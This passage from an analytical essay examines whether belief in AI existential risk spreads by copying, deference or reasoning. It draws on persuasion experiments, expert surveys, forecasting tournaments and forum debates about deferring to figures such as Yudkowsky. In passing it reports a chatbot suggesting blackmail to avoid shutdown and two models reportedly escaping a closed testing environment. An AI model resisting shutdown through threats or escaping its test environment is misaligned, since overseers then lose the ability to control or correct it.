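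The view counts don't fit the data-centre explanation very well. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, but his post got about a sixth as many views as Leike's did in 2024, when hardly anyone was protesting about data centres. The comparison slightly understates the views Sharma's post received, because his figure covers only two days.

Readers in September also had more evidence, because senior colleagues at Anthropic had publicly supported Coxon and two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment in July. Three posts are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

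View counts don't measure how many people believe a warning. Lichtenberg writes at one point of over 100 million accounts, but the same account can view a post several times, and people who think a warning is ridiculous also look at it. Views also depend heavily on presentation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a video by Drew Spartz about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly at first, then reached 10 million views after Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder".

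Surveys of the same people before and after the post could help separate the two explanations. If hostility to data centres was the reason, fear of AI should have risen most in places with a dispute about one. If repetition was the reason, fear should have risen most among people who repeatedly saw the post or the coverage, wherever they lived. But the people who saw it most often may already have been interested.

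### Paid campaigns that look like contagion

Warnings about AI have sponsors, as tetracycline did. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects about AI safety and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The eight-week Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators, who must devote 60% of their content during that time to AI's effects on society.

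These campaigns are an outside cause. Suppose Colin and his sister each watch the sponsored SciShow episode alone, and he becomes worried about AI on Monday and she does on Wednesday. In a survey, it would look as if he had convinced her. Many such pairs would produce the clustering among friends that Aral and colleagues found. Similarly, creators who all begin to discuss AI in the same month would look as if they were copying one another.

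A message can spread through someone who doesn't believe it. Hank Green, who made the sponsored video for SciShow, told the newspaper that he takes several views seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. A chart of who passed the message to whom would include him, although he didn't adopt the belief.

To account for the campaigns, researchers would need to know which videos were sponsored and when those videos were released. They could then compare the beliefs of a sponsored channel's regular viewers with those of viewers of a similar unsponsored channel, before and after the video. They would also have to include opposing campaigns, since Meta, OpenAI and some of President Trump's allies in the technology industry have funded political groups that attack believers in AI risk as "doomers".

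Even so, sponsored videos may have little effect on belief. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked human extinction last among possible worries about AI, below job losses and harm to relationships.

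## Whether believers respond to the quality of arguments

If the argument Ruth heard had been bad, she would have stayed calm, but Anders would still have become worried because he followed his colleagues. An experimenter can test for this difference by giving some people a good argument and others a bad argument for the same conclusion, then checking whether the two groups' beliefs differ.

### Separating the argument from its source

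Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) ran what became the standard version of this test in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They played 145 University of Missouri students recordings proposing that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Some heard strong arguments, for example that falling test scores had recovered at universities with such an exam. Others heard weak ones, for example that a friend of the author had taken the exam and now had a prestigious job.

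Half the students believed the proposal came from a commission led by a Princeton professor, and half that it came from a high school class. The experimenters also told half of them that the exam might begin the following year, and the rest that it would take ten years. The table shows average support for the exam on a standardised scale, where 0 is the average of all participants.

| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
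|---|---|---|
| Strong, professor's commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, high school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, professor's commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, high school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam themselves, strong arguments raised support by about 1.1, while the professor raised it by only 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, the professor raised support by 0.7 and strong arguments by 0.3. Someone who expects AI to threaten her own life soon may therefore weigh the arguments more carefully than someone who sees it as a problem for the next century.

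Students who remembered more of the arguments were no more likely to agree with them. A believer who can't name an argument for AI risk may therefore have judged one carefully and then forgotten it.

Argument strength is hard to define. Petty and colleagues chose their strong arguments because other students had responded to them with mostly favourable thoughts, so "strong" meant persuasive, not necessarily sound. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) discusses work by Areni and Lutz, who asked people to rate the arguments used in this research. The strong arguments described more desirable consequences of the exam, but people didn't think those consequences were any more likely. An experiment on AI risk could have a similar problem if its "strong" essay merely described a more frightening disaster.

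Giving people more arguments doesn't show whether they respond to the quality of those arguments. In an experiment by Chaiken (1980), people who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more when they read six arguments than when they read fewer. Petty and colleagues objected that readers can notice how long a list is without thinking about the arguments on it.

### A version for AI risk

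Researchers could recruit 400 people and ask for their p(doom) before and after they read an essay on the dangers of AI. Half would read a sound argument. The other half would read an essay of the same length that described the same disaster, but one step of its argument wouldn't follow from the others. The researchers would also tell half the readers of each essay about a real poll in which most of their colleagues agreed with its conclusion, and the other half about a real poll of different colleagues in which few did. These invented figures show the average rise in p(doom), in percentage points:

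| Essay | If readers copy | If readers reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, most colleagues agree | 8 | 8 |
| Sound, few colleagues agree | 1 | 7 |
| Flawed, most colleagues agree | 7 | 1 |
| Flawed, few colleagues agree | 0 | 0 |

The effect of the argument is the average rise for the sound essay minus the average rise for the flawed one. If readers copy, it is

(8 + 1) / 2 − (7 + 0) / 2 = 1 point

and if they reason, it is

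(8 + 7) / 2 − (1 + 0) / 2 = 7 points

The effect of colleagues would be 7 points if readers copy and 1 point if they reason. A sample of 400 people should be enough to tell copying from reasoning, because each effect would have a standard error of 1.5 points if individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points. A further group should read something unrelated to show how much answers drift on their own, since the experiment with "1 in X" answers suggested that many people have no settled figure in mind.

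When someone becomes worried after hearing a good argument from people who all accept it, an observer can't tell whether she responded to the argument or copied the people. Newcomers to a group that works on AI safety are often in this situation.

To detect deference, the researchers could also vary the author's credentials, as in the experiment with the expert's 7%.

This experiment would show how people respond to a new essay, but not how today's believers came to believe. To learn about them, researchers could find an argument each believer relies on, show her a real mistake in it, and see whether she becomes less worried. Even a believer who passed this test could be wrong if she had mostly seen arguments that other people had selected to support one side.

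### What experts did after reading about AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on AI risk that varies argument and source separately. Severin Field did something a little like it in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of machine learning papers, and about 10% responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale. Each then read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again:

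- Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, summarising fears about AI systems with the wrong goals
- Bill Joy's influential warning about technology, which is mostly about technologies other than AI
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of what AI may do in the near future
- an article from the magazine WIRED that didn't mention existential risk, for comparison

The experts rated Russell's passage the most convincing. On average they became slightly more concerned after reading, but the changes were too small to show that any passage had an effect. Field thinks the similar responses to such different passages reflect settled worldviews, and that people may be defensive about their beliefs.

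The survey was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 points or more between two passages, which is a lot to expect from less than five minutes of reading. The passages also differed in author, subject and style, so if Russell's had changed many minds, either his argument or his reputation could have been the reason.

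Field also asked how well the experts knew certain ideas. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence (machines with different goals seeking the same things). The survey's detailed results show that this is a mistake:

| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem (making AI pursue human values) | 33% | 20% | 47% |
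| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than people) | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (AI that does what a wiser humanity would want) | 77% | 15% | 8% |

The middle column is 100% minus the other two. At least 37% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, and the true share is probably higher, because some of the other 63% had heard the term but knew nothing more. Many were also unfamiliar with specialised terms from ordinary machine learning. For example, 41% had never heard of Markov random fields or knew only the name.

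Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some skepticism may come from not knowing the research. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. It is also unclear whether learning the idea made experts worried, since some may have learned it because they were already worried or had joined a group where everybody talks about it.

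The experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can always turn off, and tended to think the risks were overstated. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Each set of beliefs fits together logically, so reasoning could have produced the clusters as easily as copying.

A shared belief that the others don't support would be better evidence of copying. One of the nine statements was that some AI systems, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about. That is no reason to expect extinction, but safety researchers rated the statement 4.29 on average, compared with 3.29 for academics. They may have picked up both beliefs from the same group of people. However, every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so there were probably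 only seven of them, and most came from a single fellowship programme. Across the whole sample, Field found almost no relationship between agreement with the welfare statement and agreement with the others.

### What the Harvard audience heard

Kestin and Soares found a clearer shift at their Harvard lecture, where the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Kestin questioned him for 35. Kestin countered, among other things, that language models learn from human writing, which might make them better at understanding what people value.

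The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis that people who changed their estimates tended to raise them, over the hypothesis that they were equally likely to raise or lower them. This is good evidence that the event made people more worried, but it doesn't favour reasoning over copying, because both would have produced a rise.

Attendees also became more confident, especially those who knew little about the subject. Kestin and Soares note that people who changed their estimates tended to gain confidence, and take this as further evidence that these people had updated their beliefs. But the students in Zurich also grew more confident after seeing other people's estimates, without hearing any arguments.

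Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. That would be a sign of reasoning, but two people are too few to show that this happened. To test whether the argument's quality mattered, the organisers would have needed a second audience that heard Soares make a worse case.

### Two camps that argued for eight weeks

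A lecture gives people little time to examine an argument, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried much longer discussions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on various dangers made predictions and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

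Some readers thought the superforecasters hadn't properly understood the arguments. The institute therefore arranged a more intensive debate in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They later published the study in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. The study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and other people in effective altruism recommended the 11 concerned participants. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and in moderated video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views.

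| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 0 | 6 |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 5 | 4 |

The figures are for an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The table leaves out one skeptic who raised an estimate only to correct a typo.

Hardly any of the concerned participants seem to have changed their estimates because of the skeptics' arguments. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators had begun to respond. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. One decided that AI might take control without causing the kind of catastrophe in the question, and one gave no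 reason. Responding to political news is still reasoning, and these people became less worried even though their own group was alarmed.

The small change in participants' estimates after eight weeks of debate is weak evidence of copying, because someone who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to change her estimate when she hears it again. Most of the concerned participants had worked on the subject for a living, and the skeptics had already debated it in the tournament. Suppose that a person who copied her camp's view has an 85% chance of keeping roughly the same estimate, and a person who weighed the arguments years ago has an 80% chance. An estimate that stays roughly the same then favours copying by only 1.06 to 1.

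The skeptics didn't change their views much either, so if that were a sign of copying, it would count against them too. Both camps could also summarise each other's best arguments. The skeptics knew why AI systems might seek power, and the concerned participants knew why killing every human would be difficult. The disagreement therefore probably didn't come from misunderstanding, although people can summarise an argument without having judged it fairly.

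People who know a subject well may also defend what they already believe. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation with two experiments, argues that a personal stake leads people to judge arguments fairly only when they know little about the topic. If so, informed people on both sides could resist a good argument even if they had reached their beliefs by reasoning.

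Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two camps disagreed about what makes an argument good. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The skeptics distrusted these arguments but said that a real demonstration of dangerous AI would change their minds. The skeptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others.

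These differences may reflect temperament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* says that the skeptics may have been more conscientious, and that some early reviewers wondered whether the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. That would be a form of selection, and it would complicate an experiment with sound and flawed essays, because one camp might call an essay sound while the other called it speculation. Both camps would have to agree on the flaw before the experiment began.

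### If their peers changed their minds

The debaters also looked for questions whose answers would change their estimates. The researchers rated a question as more informative if its answer would change a person's estimate more on average. One of the most informative questions for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

Suppose Priya puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that her peers will be much less worried by 2030. If that happens, her estimate will fall to 9%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29%. Her answers are consistent, because

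0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 29% = 25%

Priya may say this because she expects her peers to become less worried only if someone discovers a reliable way to control AI, in which case their change of mind would be a sign of good news. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than a wish to conform, though they say they haven't yet separated the two. Their interpretation is reasonable, because people who trust their peers' reasoning should expect a change of mind to have a cause. But Priya might still be deferring to her peers, since she could accept their judgment of the discovery without examining it herself.

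Researchers could separate these possibilities with one more question. Let U be the catastrophe, C her peers' change of mind, and E all the evidence that caused it. They would ask Priya for

P(U | E) and P(U | C and E)

If the two are equal, her peers' opinion matters to her only because it points to the evidence. If the second is lower, their opinion affects her even after she has seen what they saw. She might be deferring to them because she thinks they judge the evidence better than she does, or she might want to agree with them. Her answers would still only be predictions about herself, and people may not realise how much they want to fit in.

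### How the forecasts had fared by 2025

The 2022 tournament also included short-term questions. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
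| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. On two climate questions, the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by almost twice as much. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

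Tournament participants who made better short-term predictions were no more or less worried about long-term dangers. A link between accuracy and worry would not have shown how they formed their beliefs, because a prediction copied from a well-informed colleague is as accurate as the colleague's own. The results cover the whole tournament, so they don't show how well the 22 people in the 2023 debate predicted. Most of that debate's questions won't be settled until 2030.

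### When the arguments change

If people believe something because of an argument, they should become less confident when they give up one of its premises. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) provides some evidence that this may not have happened with AI risk. The essay starts from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argued that AI systems would be hard to align with human values and would probably improve in a sudden jump. The jump mattered because it could give one system an overwhelming advantage before people could learn from their mistakes.

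Later writers gave up some of these claims. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that AI systems with the wrong goals could gradually push human values aside even without a jump. Others worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode human values. Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed, and that it wasn't always clear which ones motivated people working on the problem.

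A skeptic could conclude that these people had settled on their belief first and looked for reasons afterwards. Suppose Nadia thinks a sudden jump is 70% likely, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 26% with a jump and 6% without one. Her overall estimate is

0.7 × 26% + 0.3 × 6% = 20%

If she later decides that a jump is only 20% likely, her estimate should fall to 10%. If her estimate stays at 20%, her belief probably didn't depend much on the premise. If Christiano's argument then persuades her that a gradual transition carries a 15% risk, her estimate should rise again, to about 17%. Someone who compared only her first and last answers would think she had barely responded, although she had changed her estimate twice for good reasons.

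A true belief can also outlast a bad argument for it. Alfred Wegener was right that continents move but wrong about what moves them. Geologists later found a better explanation and much stronger evidence that they move.

For AI, the conclusion changed along with the arguments. Adamczewski writes that the dangers unrelated to alignment are rarely existential, and that Christiano and Grace seemed undecided whether to call their own scenario an existential risk. People who dropped the argument from a sudden jump and then argued for a milder conclusion behaved as we would expect if they were reasoning.

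The arguments may also have changed less than they seem. A reader who replied to Adamczewski on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, pointed out that countries would race to build AI because they expected sudden progress to give the first one an advantage. Worries about an arms race therefore still depend on people expecting sudden progress, even if it never happens. People also still argue that AI systems would seek power in pursuit of their goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review this as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk.

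Some of the scrutiny came from people who took the danger seriously. Adamczewski wrote the essay at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. The institute's website also carried *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), a long interview about weaknesses in the case that Bostrom and others had made. This is some evidence that at least part of the community was weighing its arguments, though the work of a few careful critics doesn't show how everyone else formed their beliefs.

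To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, because those who defended a sudden jump in 2014 may not be the ones who defended gradual change in 2019. They could ask believers every year for their p(doom), their estimate of the chance of a sudden jump, and the argument they find most convincing. The most informative answers would come from believers who had given up a premise they once relied on and hadn't yet replaced it with another argument.

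## What believers say about whom they follow

Another way to find out how people came to a belief is to ask them. People who work on AI safety discuss quite openly how much they defer to one another, though mostly on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will match or surpass human abilities. Timelines differ from p(doom), but people can adopt either from others.

### The worry that everyone is quoting the same ten people

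Clarke (2022) observed in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that it had become fashionable to ask people for their timelines, but that people rarely said how they had arrived at a date. Clarke suspected that only a small fraction had worked one out for themselves. The rest might be treating one another's dates as independent opinions when they all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people", where ten was Clarke's guess.

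Suppose Leila has no idea whether AI will transform the economy by 2040, so she starts at even odds. Five friends tell her it will. She doubles her odds for each independent opinion, so her conclusion depends on how many of the five she thinks are independent.

| What Leila believes about her friends | Independent opinions | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each worked it out alone | 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
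| Three follow one forecaster and two follow another | 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| All five follow the same forecaster | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

If her friends don't name their sources, Leila may end up with a 97% estimate based on one person's forecast. Clarke feared that such double counting would make people overconfident, and that a whole community could think it had settled a question when it had only heard the same answer many times.

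As a remedy, Clarke proposed that people say whom they defer to and how, including when they discuss p(doom). A friend might say that she simply trusts a certain forecaster, or that she spent half an hour putting her own numbers into someone else's model without checking its assumptions. Leila could then count each source once, much as Mina could reconsider after learning that Tom was only following Vera.

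Naming sources removes only the double counting that people know about. If the two forecasters in the middle row had influenced each other, Leila would still be double counting. People may also not notice that they are deferring. A commenter, Emrik, replied to Clarke that someone who hears technical reasons from an admired expert may believe she is weighing the reasons when she is really taking the expert's word. Clarke admitted to often doing something similar. Emrik also recalled reading the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, in 2014 and 2015. The case for dangerous AI seemed to make sense, but Emrik accepted it mostly because Yudkowsky was so obviously smarter.

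Another commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, once tried to trace a belief to its source. In 2018 more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. He spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. All these opinions together may therefore have been little more evidence than a single opinion. But Hassabis was right, and AI passed the threshold about a year later. Gaensbauer was writing from memory four years afterwards and could no longer say what the threshold was.

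### Whom 91 forum users named

In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered a survey linked at the end of a post by Clarke. They ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that the two most common answers, each given at least twice as often as any other, were "myself", for people who relied on their own view, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra had written a long report, known as Bioanchors, that forecasts AI by comparing the computing power it needs with that of the brain.

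Four people came next, each named about twice as often as anyone below them or more:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who also suggested the survey
- Paul Christiano, who had argued that AI could cause a catastrophe without a sudden jump
- Eliezer Yudkowsky
- Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy

These rankings imply that at most 45 respondents named Yudkowsky, because Cotra received at least twice as many mentions as he did and can't have received more than 91. By the same reasoning, no more than about 22 named any one person outside the leading group. When Clarke gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed a little, but the overall picture didn't.

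Some of these people share assumptions, so counting them separately overstates how much their views vary. In *AI timelines deference*, the code behind the analysis, McCaffary therefore grouped people who had written a report together or often expressed similar views in public. He put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bioanchors report in an Open Philanthropy group, put Yudkowsky and MIRI in a separate group, and counted Kokotajlo individually.

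This grouping turns three of the five leading names into a single source. The rankings imply that the Open Philanthropy group received at least twice as many mentions as the MIRI group. If the correlation between the errors of Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano were 0.8, a respondent who named all three would be relying on the equivalent of only about 1.2 independent sources, by the formula for correlated opinions. The grouping is a matter of judgment, and Clarke says that others would be possible.

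The survey partly supports Clarke's worry, because a few people received a large share of the mentions. But Clarke had expected less variety among the people named and fewer respondents who claimed a view of their own.

The answers look more like deference than copying. Most of the people named most often had published long explanations of their forecasts. Fewer respondents than Clarke expected relied on the AI Impacts surveys or on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, although both would be natural choices for someone who wanted to follow the crowd. But the question may have produced this result, because it asked respondents whom they deferred to, and someone who had picked up a forecast from friends over lunch might not think of that as deferring.

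### Why "myself" is hard to interpret

Having an independent view earns respect on these forums, and Clarke thought that this might have attracted people with such views to the survey. A commenter, jtm, added that even anonymous respondents may not want to admit to themselves that they lack an independent view, and suggested that the survey really showed whom people "claim to defer to".

One forum user who had taken the survey couldn't remember whether "myself" had been among the answers, but thought it likely. Looking back, the user described a mixture of confusion, strong intuitions and beliefs picked up from the people around them. That is close to what Anders did, and an answer of "myself" would have hidden it. This is one person's recollection, so it doesn't show how many others did the same.

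The answer "myself" may sometimes be neither true nor false, because there is no agreed standard for how closely a person must examine an argument before the conclusion counts as her own. Ruth read two critics before she made up her mind, but someone else might answer "myself" after reading a summary of Cotra's report and finding it plausible.

People can also give a good reason that wasn't their actual motive. In *The problem of graceful deference*, an AI safety researcher recalls explaining a choice of research topic with a technical argument. The researcher now thinks the better answer would have been that Yudkowsky was working on the topic, that it seemed interesting, and that it suited someone who knew maths. The technical argument was also true, so an interviewer would have had no reason to doubt it. According to the essay, this sort of deference led many people to put too much effort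 into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI. This is deference about what to work on, though, which is different from believing AI is dangerous because Yudkowsky does.

The survey was also open to anyone, and respondents had come through a post that urged people to be honest about deferring, which may have made them readier than other forum users to name someone else. Kokotajlo may have done well partly because his readers were more likely to hear about a survey he had suggested. The survey recorded only an order of preference, so a person who relied almost entirely on Cotra could give the same answer as one who gave her slightly more weight than two others.

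Even a perfect sample would have left the main question open, because the survey didn't ask about danger. Someone can take Cotra's date for the arrival of AI and then judge for herself whether the AI will be safe. Someone else might work out her own date but accept Yudkowsky's word that the outcome will be terrible.

The survey also didn't trace where the people named got their views. Clarke suspected that some of those named less often deferred to those named most often, which would mean there was more deference than the results show. Respondents may also have considered someone an independent thinker when that person would have named somebody else they deferred to.

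### The reaction to "Death with Dignity"

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay on LessWrong known as "Death with Dignity". He wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and that the most people could do was die with dignity, by which he meant keep working to improve humanity's chances, however poor. The essay alarmed a lot of readers.

Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that people should be wary of deferring to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he apparently thought that his own small team would build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel admits that he picked unflattering examples, and Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the first prediction. Garfinkel himself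 takes AI risk seriously. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent, which he called extremely high.

In the discussion that followed, he explained why he thought deference was widespread. He said Yudkowsky's essay had a large effect even though it contained no substantial new argument, and he couldn't imagine a similar essay by anybody else having nearly as much effect. He concluded that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence people beyond the effect of his arguments.

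This reasoning resembles the experiments that vary an argument and its source separately. If a message changes people's minds without giving an argument, something else must have changed them. But Garfinkel only imagined the comparison with another author, and he had no measurements of what readers believed before and after reading.

One reply was that Yudkowsky had made his arguments earlier, so readers might have taken the essay seriously because they already knew his reasons. He had spent more than 15 years explaining why AI would be hard to control, and had recently written hundreds of thousands of words about it in a series of published conversations with other researchers. Another commenter doubted that many people had read those conversations, which were very long and had no summaries. Even readers who could recite every step of the arguments might have deferred to Yudkowsky on how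 strong they were, because of his status or his confident, emotional style.

The timing gives some evidence about why readers became alarmed. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, an unsigned list, quotes similar remarks from six of the conversations, which came out between November 2021 and early March 2022. In the first, Yudkowsky already described the situation as "incredibly grim". Anyone who had followed the conversations therefore knew both his reasons and his conclusion, and should have become alarmed before April whether they were reasoning or deferring. Readers who became alarmed only in April had probably either missed the conversations, which fits Garfinkel's explanation, or responded to how bluntly Yudkowsky now put it, which is closer to an availability cascade.

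The essay discussed probabilities, but much of it was about how to behave when the odds are bad, including the temptation to fool oneself or to abandon ethical rules out of desperation. Some people who discussed the essay may have been reacting to that part.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to Garfinkel on different grounds. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought people should still defer to the general direction of his views, because the main use of deference is to find out which ideas to take seriously. He saw effective altruists' strong move towards those views over the previous decade as better evidence of Yudkowsky's judgment. This is good evidence only if they moved because they had examined his arguments or because events had supported them. If they moved because they trusted him, their agreement is no better evidence than that of the followers of Goldman's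 guru.

Ngo also pointed out a danger in judging people by how well calibrated they sound. Some people state what their own analysis suggests, while others first adjust their estimate towards what everybody else thinks. The second group may look more sensible, but anyone who defers to them is partly deferring to the people they deferred to. To avoid double counting, people should give two estimates, one before adjusting for other people's opinions and one after.

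Despite their tone, the two sides agreed that many people deferred to Yudkowsky too much. Even a commenter who considered him one of the best people to listen to on AI thought so, as did a MIRI employee. These admissions are probably better evidence than the reaction to a single essay, since both people thought highly of Yudkowsky and had little reason to exaggerate. They don't show how many believers defer to him, or how many would change their minds if he did.

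No survey from 2024 to 2026 seems to have asked AI safety researchers how they formed their views. AI Impacts and others have continued to collect estimates, but have not asked respondents whom they got them from. Researchers could repeat Clarke's survey, inviting everyone at a set of organisations instead of relying on volunteers, and asking about timelines and danger separately. They could then put the same questions to the people respondents named, and to the people those people named, until they reached someone who had done the analysis or a name already on the list.

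## How much evidence the skeptics' accounts supply

Several skeptics have published explanations of why so many people believe in AI risk. Most of these explanations include something like copying, but they mix it with selection, financial incentives and bad arguments. Evidence for one of these causes may not be evidence for another. For example, a company that exaggerates the power of its AI to impress investors isn't copying anybody, and neither is someone who works out a bad argument alone.

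### When one side does most of the arguing

*My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023), gives one of the most detailed explanations. Sempere thinks a small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into finding arguments against. Suppose the arguments found on each side are equally good on average and vary equally in strength, but one side has found 100 and the other only 10. The first side then has a 91% chance (100/110) of having the strongest argument, so a reader who judges every argument fairly could still end up on the wrong side.

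Members of Sempere's forecasting group, Samotsvety, suggested that the imbalance might last because people who think the case for AI risk is nonsense would usually rather work on something else than spend years refuting it. They compared this to Christian theology, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics.

Listeners can also drop out partway through an argument. Suppose 1,000 people start listening to one with four steps. Each step convinces 70% of the people who hear it, and the rest stop listening.

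| Step | People who hear it | People it convinces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 2 | 700 | 490 |
| 3 | 490 | 343 |
| 4 | 343 | 240 |

Of the 343 people who heard the whole argument, 70% believe it, but it would have convinced only 24% of the original thousand. Believers will also notice that whichever step a skeptic rejects, most people who heard that step accepted it.

All 240 believers in this example judged the argument for themselves rather than copying anyone, so a skeptic who proved that belief in AI risk spread this way would have shown shared reasoning combined with selection. The belief could also be true, since, as the forecasters point out, defenders of evolution have the same advantage over creationists. But it would be a mistake to trust the argument just because most people who have studied it accept it.

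Sempere doesn't count the arguments on either side or the people who dropped out. The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate partly corrected the imbalance, because the skeptics typically spent much longer on it than the concerned participants. The two camps still disagreed at the end, but eight weeks is short compared with a career.

### Moving to the Bay Area

Sempere comes closest to describing copying. He says people often raise their estimates of the risk after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area. He suspects that leaders of the movement there treat arguments for high risk as the rational ones, which gives newcomers a social reason to be persuaded. He calls the belief part of a "memeplex", a bundle of ideas that spread together.

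He doesn't say how many people he has in mind or how much their estimates changed. Without surveys from before and after the move, selection and shared reasoning could explain the pattern equally well.

Sempere also felt pressure to conform. The researcher Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, a method that tends to give lower figures. Nate Soares of MIRI argued that this method is biased. Sempere wanted to give some weight to both views, but he felt that people around him expected him to treat the question as settled. His account is first-hand evidence of this pressure, though he didn't give in to it.

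Sempere also quotes a former co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking, who wrote that a usually hidden aim of the workshops was to lure people into being scared about AI risk "in a very particular way". Sempere had taken part in a rationality camp for young people that CFAR helped to run until 2019. He thinks that isolating people from their normal lives makes them more receptive to strange ideas, whether or not the ideas are right. If so, participants weren't responding only to the quality of the arguments. But neither he nor the co-founder reports what participants believed before, just after or a year later.

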